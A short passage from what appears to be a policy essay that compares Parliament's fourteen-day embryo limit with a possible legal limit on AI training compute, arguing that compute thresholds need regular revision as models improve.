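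Parliament was able to set a workable limit decades before the technology reached it because days are easy to count and an embryo on its fourteenth day is at much the same stage now as it was in 1990. A limit on computing operations is just as easy to write into law, but 10^25 operations will produce a more capable model in 2030 than they do in 2026. Someone would have to revise an AI limit every year or so, judging each time how close the latest models were to the danger. The lack of a settled definition is a good reason not to make "superintelligence" the test in a criminal law, but Parliament can still set a limit on something it can measure.
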